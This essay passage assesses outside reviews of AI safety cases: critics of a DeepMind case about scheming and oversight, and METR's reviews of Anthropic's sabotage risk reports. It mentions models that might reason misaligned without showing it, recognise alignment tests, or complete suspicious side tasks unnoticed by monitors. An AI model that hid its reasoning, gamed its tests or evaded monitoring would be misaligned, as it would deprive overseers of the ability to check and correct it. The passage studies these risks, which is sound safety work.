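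The main claim in DeepMind's diagram was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose this broad wording on purpose, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is a good reason to doubt that assumption. DeepMind could also reply that both cases were accidents, whereas its paper was about scheming, but that would be a fair defence only of a narrower claim.

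DeepMind's safety case argued carefully about a hidden failure but neglected a visible one, which is the opposite of what people usually worry about. The reviewers' best counter-example was a mistake that millions of people noticed immediately because their computers crashed.

### How much the review could settle

The review appeared nearly a year after the safety case. DeepMind had expected its argument to cover only the model's immediate successors over the next four months, so the criticisms came out after that period had ended. A company that wanted this kind of review before a release would have to involve the reviewers much earlier or pay for more of them.

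The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had ever used the safety case to decide on a release, but they judged it by the standards for a release decision. If it was meant as a research paper, some of the missing paperwork is easier to excuse. The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and aren't unique to DeepMind.

The reviewers also depended on what DeepMind chose to publish. They couldn't find a full analysis of the ways the model might cause harm, so they wrote their own. DeepMind may have had a better one that it kept private. An outsider who finds a gap in a published argument often can't tell whether the company overlooked the problem or just left it out of the paper.

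The review's most basic limit is that the reviewers only interpreted DeepMind's test results, without running their own tests or examining the model's internals. They argue that behavioural tests can't provide enough assurance for a system that could do severe harm, since safety-critical industries often aim for failure rates of about one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low would take about three billion trials without a failure, all of them representative of real use. The review gives good reason to be less confident in DeepMind's argument, but it provides no new evidence about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme.

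The reviewers also had an interest in the outcome. They set out to investigate the value of outside review and concluded that it was valuable, and one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to create Assurance 2.0. They deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, which is a sensible way to counter a developer's bias in its own favour. But reviewers with that aim would probably find gaps in a good safety case as well, so we can't infer much from the number they found without knowing how many they would find in a good one. To their credit, they report that the two members who weighed the test evidence found the exercise useful but its results "not directly useful".

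A written argument can still rest on a visible success. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe how Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to pilots, and a series of fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that AI benchmark scores are visible properties of one component and don't by themselves establish that the whole system is safe.

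They also warn against safety paperwork that becomes a ritual. In many of the disasters they discuss, people knew about the danger beforehand and their organisations didn't act on it. Writing down a hidden failure, as DeepMind did, helps only if someone then has to act on it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had much better access when it reviewed three arguments that Anthropic had made about its own models. Its reviews were, in order, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Sabotage here means actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe.

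| Review | What Anthropic argued | METR's verdict | METR's main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agreed | The models might do simple misaligned reasoning without showing it |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agreed | The model might recognise the tests of its alignment |
| May 2026 | The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Agreed, but not on the report's evidence | Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff |

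For the first review, METR read the complete report, interviewed staff and asked whether any employee had raised concerns about it. For the second, it asked more than two dozen follow-up questions, and some of the answers changed its view. Anthropic admitted privately that there were flaws in an experiment testing whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes. The six reviewers of DeepMind's case had no way to get this kind of information.

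Anthropic also revised its reports in response. During the first review, METR's objections fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 significant and 9 minor. But METR dropped or softened some objections because of information the public can't see, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of either 2026 review.
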